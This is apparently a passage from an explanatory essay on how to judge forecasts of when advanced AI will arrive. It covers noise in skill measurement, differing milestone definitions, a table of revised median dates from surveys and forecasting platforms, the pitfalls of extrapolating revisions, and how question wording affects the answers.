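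A poor short-range record may be more informative than a good one. A forecaster who is badly wrong about the current doubling time will usually be even further off after ten years, unless a later change of speed cancels the error. But forecasters can show skill only at longer range, as the nuclear specialists studied by Tetlock and colleagues did.

Luck would also hide much of any real connection. If r is the correlation between forecasters' true skills at the two horizons, the correlation between their measured skills is about

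r√(R₁R₁₀),

where R₁ and R₁₀ are the shares of the variation in one-year and ten-year scores that reflect lasting differences in skill. Suppose r is 0.8, half the variation in one-year scores reflects skill, and a tenth of the variation in ten-year scores does. The measured correlation would be only 0.18. An evaluator would need about 240 forecasters for a good chance of detecting it, more than the 169 in the 2022 tournament.

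Even then, a correlation from a single origin could mislead. If AI keeps advancing faster than most people expect, optimists will do well on both one-year and ten-year forecasts, whether or not they have better judgement. The evaluator needs several origins, ideally including some from periods when progress slowed.

Forecasts over intermediate horizons can provide an earlier answer. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to test whether accuracy over the first few years predicts accuracy at five to eight years. If the link is weak, there will be little reason to expect a stronger one at ten years.

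## What do the moving dates for advanced AI show?

Many people have forecast the arrival of advanced AI more than once, and their dates have moved, some by decades. An evaluator can study these revisions now, before anyone can grade the ten-year forecasts from these tournaments.

### Seven different events

The dates refer to different events, so they can't form a single series. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times about "high-level machine intelligence". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The group also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

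Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and "general AI". The first requires one system to pass several tests. These include solving the maths part of a US college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, according to The Decoder. The second has four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this definition too strict, because robots lag behind other AI, but also too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

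The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder". Kokotajlo and colleagues define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November 2026 the project turned to a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

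The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10-per-cent professional in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the 2026 *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so readers may never agree on whether the prediction came true.

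The table gives the median date for each event. Some entries are approximate because the source reported only a distance or a change.

| Event | Forecast origin | Median date | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (survey of AI authors) | 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| | 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 years |
| | October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| | December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |
| Every occupation (same survey) | 2022 | 2164 | 142 years |
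| | October 2023 | 2116 | 93 years |
| | December 2024 | 2098 | 74 years |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| | March 2023 | Mid-2025 | Just over 2 years |
| | August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| | July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |
| General AI (Metaculus) | 2020 | 2070 | 50 years |
| | March 2023 | 2033 | 10 years |
| | February 2025 | 2031 | 6 years |
| | February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
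| | July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 years |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Nearly 4 years |
| | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Just over 2 years |
| Automated coder (Lifland) | January 2026 | Early 2032 | 6 years |
| | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | August 2026 | End of 2028 | Just over 2 years |
| | November 2026 | During 2027 | 2 to 14 months |
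| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 24 years |

The latest survey dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The 2022 and 2023 survey dates for every occupation come from the 2023 survey's main paper. The March 2023 Metaculus dates are calculated from the number of years remaining that Leong (2023) reported at the time in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

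The panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and they put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Together these figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the median without that assumption is later. The table has only one date from the panel, so there is no revision to study yet.

### Changes in respondents and models

A crowd's median forecast can move when new forecasters join, even if nobody changes their mind. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI had about 20 forecasters at first and 747 by the time of The Decoder's article. If 20 people with a median of 2050 are joined by 700 with a median of 2030, the crowd's median moves about 20 years earlier.

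AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next, but its *FAQ* explains that it invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. The number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. Portfolio reports that this survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less in those venues than they used to. Comparing only authors from the original two venues would show how much of the change in dates came from the wider sample.

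At the AI Futures Project, the forecasters stay the same but their model changes. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier. The project had added new AI models to its data and shortened its estimate of the doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered his requirement for an automated coder, from a METR task horizon of three years at 80 per cent success to one year. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months. So perhaps a third of the move came from the lower requirement, though this is a rough estimate because the project's model doesn't assume steady doubling.

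The project also changed the condition attached to its dates. Since August 2026 it has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, whereas some of its earlier forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. A forecaster who expected regulation to delay advanced AI by a year would make the date a year earlier just by adopting the new condition.

### Staying put, receding and approaching

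Metaculus's forecast date for general AI was about 2033 in March 2023 and October 2032 in July 2026, with a dip to about 2031 in between. Overall, the date has changed little, so the time left until then has fallen from ten years to six.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later by almost a year per year. It was just over two years away in March 2023 and still about two years away forty months later. It has moved faster recently, slipping 16 months in the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, which left it 5 months further away.

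In the surveys of AI authors, the forecast date for every task moved about 18 years closer between 2022 and the end of 2024, not counting the two years or so that passed.

A date that stays the same can mean that nothing surprising happened, as when a building project is on schedule. But under a constant hazard rate, the median should move a year later every year, so a date that stays the same implies enough unexpected progress to offset that shift. From 2016 to 2022, the survey date moved only from 2061 to 2060, according to the 2023 survey paper as quoted in *AI Impacts Survey*. With a constant hazard rate and no unexpected progress, it would have moved to 2067. So the respondents had seen either very little that surprised them or about seven years' worth of unexpected progress, and we can't tell which from the medians alone.

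The forecast date for advanced AI can recede even while AI keeps improving. The question on weakly general AI stays open until one system passes every test, including exploring Montezuma's Revenge, which developers have little commercial reason to train a model to do. The date could recede for that reason alone. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasters had expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and revenue over the previous 18 months.

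### The older predictions

The joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away comes from predictions made long before these surveys. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions made from the 1950s onwards, and just over a third of them were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They also tested whether people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and did not find that pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that the spreadsheet column they used to separate the two groups recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. It undermines the split into expert and non-expert predictions but doesn't affect the cluster of dates in the full set.

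Even so, the cluster is weak evidence of how people revise their predictions. Most of the predictions came from different people, so the collection is not a shrinking-horizon record. It also contains only predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects AI in 200 years has less reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 20. This selection could produce a cluster in every decade even if researchers' typical expectations were changing.

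A single distance can be equally misleading. In December 2024 the surveyed authors put high-level machine intelligence 18 years away, within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster. But eight years earlier the distance had been 45 years, so the forecast dates had been getting closer, not receding.

### Extending past revisions

In March 2023 a reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* tried to use the movement of Metaculus's forecasts to calculate when AI would arrive. The reader plotted the median arrival date for general AI against the date of each forecast and drew a straight line through the points. The median had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per year. On that line, the predicted arrival date would equal the date of the forecast on 9 October 2025.

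Another reader noticed that the dates had moved later throughout 2021 and then sharply earlier. On a new line fitted only to the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the predicted date moved 16 years earlier per year and reached the current date on 31 October 2023.

The arithmetic is simple. If a date is D years away and moves k years closer every year, it meets the present after

D/(k + 1) years,

where the extra 1 is the year that passes anyway. With D = 10 and k = 16, that is 0.6 years, or about seven months from March 2023.

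Both dates passed without general AI, and the lines fit the data poorly from the start. The first line implied a median of about 2040 for March 2023, when the actual median was about 2033. Downloading the data again had moved the date it gave from June to October 2025. One reader suggested that the crowd had made a single large revision in early 2022 and had hardly changed its forecast since, in which case there was no steady decline to extend. Over the next three years, the median changed by less than a year in total.

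A rational forecaster's expected revision is zero, however steeply the date has fallen so far. A past fall shows that forecasters received news or corrected a mistake, and neither implies that the date will keep falling at the same rate.

The same method can also lead to the conclusion that AI will never arrive, which isn't credible either. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later in the 11 months to July 2026, and a date that keeps moving later faster than time passes is never reached.

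### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts words its timing questions in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent one. In the "fixed-years" version, respondents give the probability that high-level machine intelligence will exist in 10, 20 or 50 years. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, they give the years by which that probability will reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, as *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* describes.

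The two versions lead to different dates, though they should lead to the same ones. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a 2022 median of 29 years away for people asked for years and 46 for people asked for probabilities. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wording probably didn't cause that change, because both surveys used both versions. But the date of 2059 or 2060 is a compromise between two quite different answers.

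The gap between "every task" and "every occupation" was even larger, at 56 years in December 2024, although an occupation is made up of tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may expect people to keep some jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought hard about the questions. Someone who compares an answer to one question with a later answer to the other will see a huge revision even if nobody changed their forecast.

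To get one median from these answers, analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

The first step can determine a median that the respondent never gave. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance within 10 years, 20 per cent within 20 and 40 per cent within 50. If the hazard rate from the last interval continues, the median is about 69 years away, but there is no median if the respondent thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that such machines will never exist.

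The second step matters just as much. If two people's forecasts have constant hazard rates and medians of 10 and 100 years, the average of their medians is 55 years. Averaging their probabilities that the event will have happened by each year instead gives a combined median of only 26 years, because the first person is fairly sure it will have happened by then.

The fixed-years answers are much easier to grade. The ten-year probabilities from the 2016 survey can be graded in 2026, and no machine can yet do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 20-year answers can be graded in 2036. This fixed-horizon record has only one outcome so far for high-level machine intelligence, and everyone who gave a low probability scores well on it. The survey's ten-year probabilities for specific tasks are more useful, because machines can now do some of those tasks but not others.

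Fixed-probabilities answers can be graded at different times, depending on the dates respondents gave. A respondent who gave a 10 per cent chance by 2025 can already be graded, but one who gave a 10 per cent chance by 2060 can't. As long as the event hasn't happened, an evaluator who grades only the dates that have passed will include only people who expected it early, and all of them will look too optimistic. Fitting a full curve to each response and using the censored log score would include everyone, but the score would partly depend on the choice of curve.

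The combined forecasts can be graded too. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The journal version gives a 10 per cent chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2027, so that forecast comes due very soon. If the event doesn't happen by then, the forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, the same as a 10 per cent forecast from anyone who expects the event in 2035 or 2200.

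### News or a poor earlier forecast?

When forecasters move a date closer, they may be responding well to surprising news, or they may be correcting an earlier date that was too late given what they could have known.

The size of a revision rarely settles the question. In 2023 the surveyed researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. People this uncertain can reasonably move their median by 13 years after important news, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

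Forecasts of nearer milestones offer some evidence for the second reading. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it that year and certainly could by 2024. Todd reports that in December 2024 they expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the result. If their probabilities followed a constant hazard rate, the researchers gave this about a 4 per cent chance of happening so soon.

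These examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Forecasts can be scored sooner when AI reaches the milestone early, so a list of what AI has already achieved will be full of forecasts that were too late. A fair test would include every task that respondents expected by a given date, such as 2027, including those AI still can't do. The early achievements may also share a cause, such as faster progress in language models.

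Both readings can be true of the same person. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September. He says he forecast something between the old trend and the new one because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. That was a reasonable response to the evidence he had. He also says he had misunderstood how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent suggests a later rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. He could have known that at the time, so this part of the revision corrected a mistake.

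An evaluator could separate the two more clearly by asking forecasters in advance how they would respond to particular news. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster's expected date for high-level machine intelligence is 2060. The forecaster gives a one in six chance that AI will write simple Python programs by 2024, and would move the expected date to 2050 if it does and 2062 if it doesn't. These answers are consistent, because 2050/6 + 2062 × 5/6 = 2060. If AI passes the milestone and the forecaster moves to 2047, they had predicted ten years of the 13-year revision, and the other three need another explanation. Judging separately whether one in six was a good estimate would require many such milestones.

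The evaluator would also need the same people to give probabilities for the same deadlines each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could provide this if its members and definition stay the same. A median would not be enough, because experts disagree so widely that a few changes in membership could move it even if every remaining expert kept the same forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of several famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

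When a forecast comes from an explicit model, an evaluator can run the old model on the new data before anyone changes its assumptions. Lifland and colleagues did something close to this in November 2026. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure they had inferred from METR's report. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. In August, the earliest forecast, Kokotajlo's, had been about the end of 2028. So if the estimated speed-up is right, the old model implied a much earlier date without any change to its assumptions.

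However, the old model had given such a large speed-up by November a very low probability, which is also a reason to doubt the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2, the date moved later again, because fewer of the remaining futures had rapid growth. They also looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.
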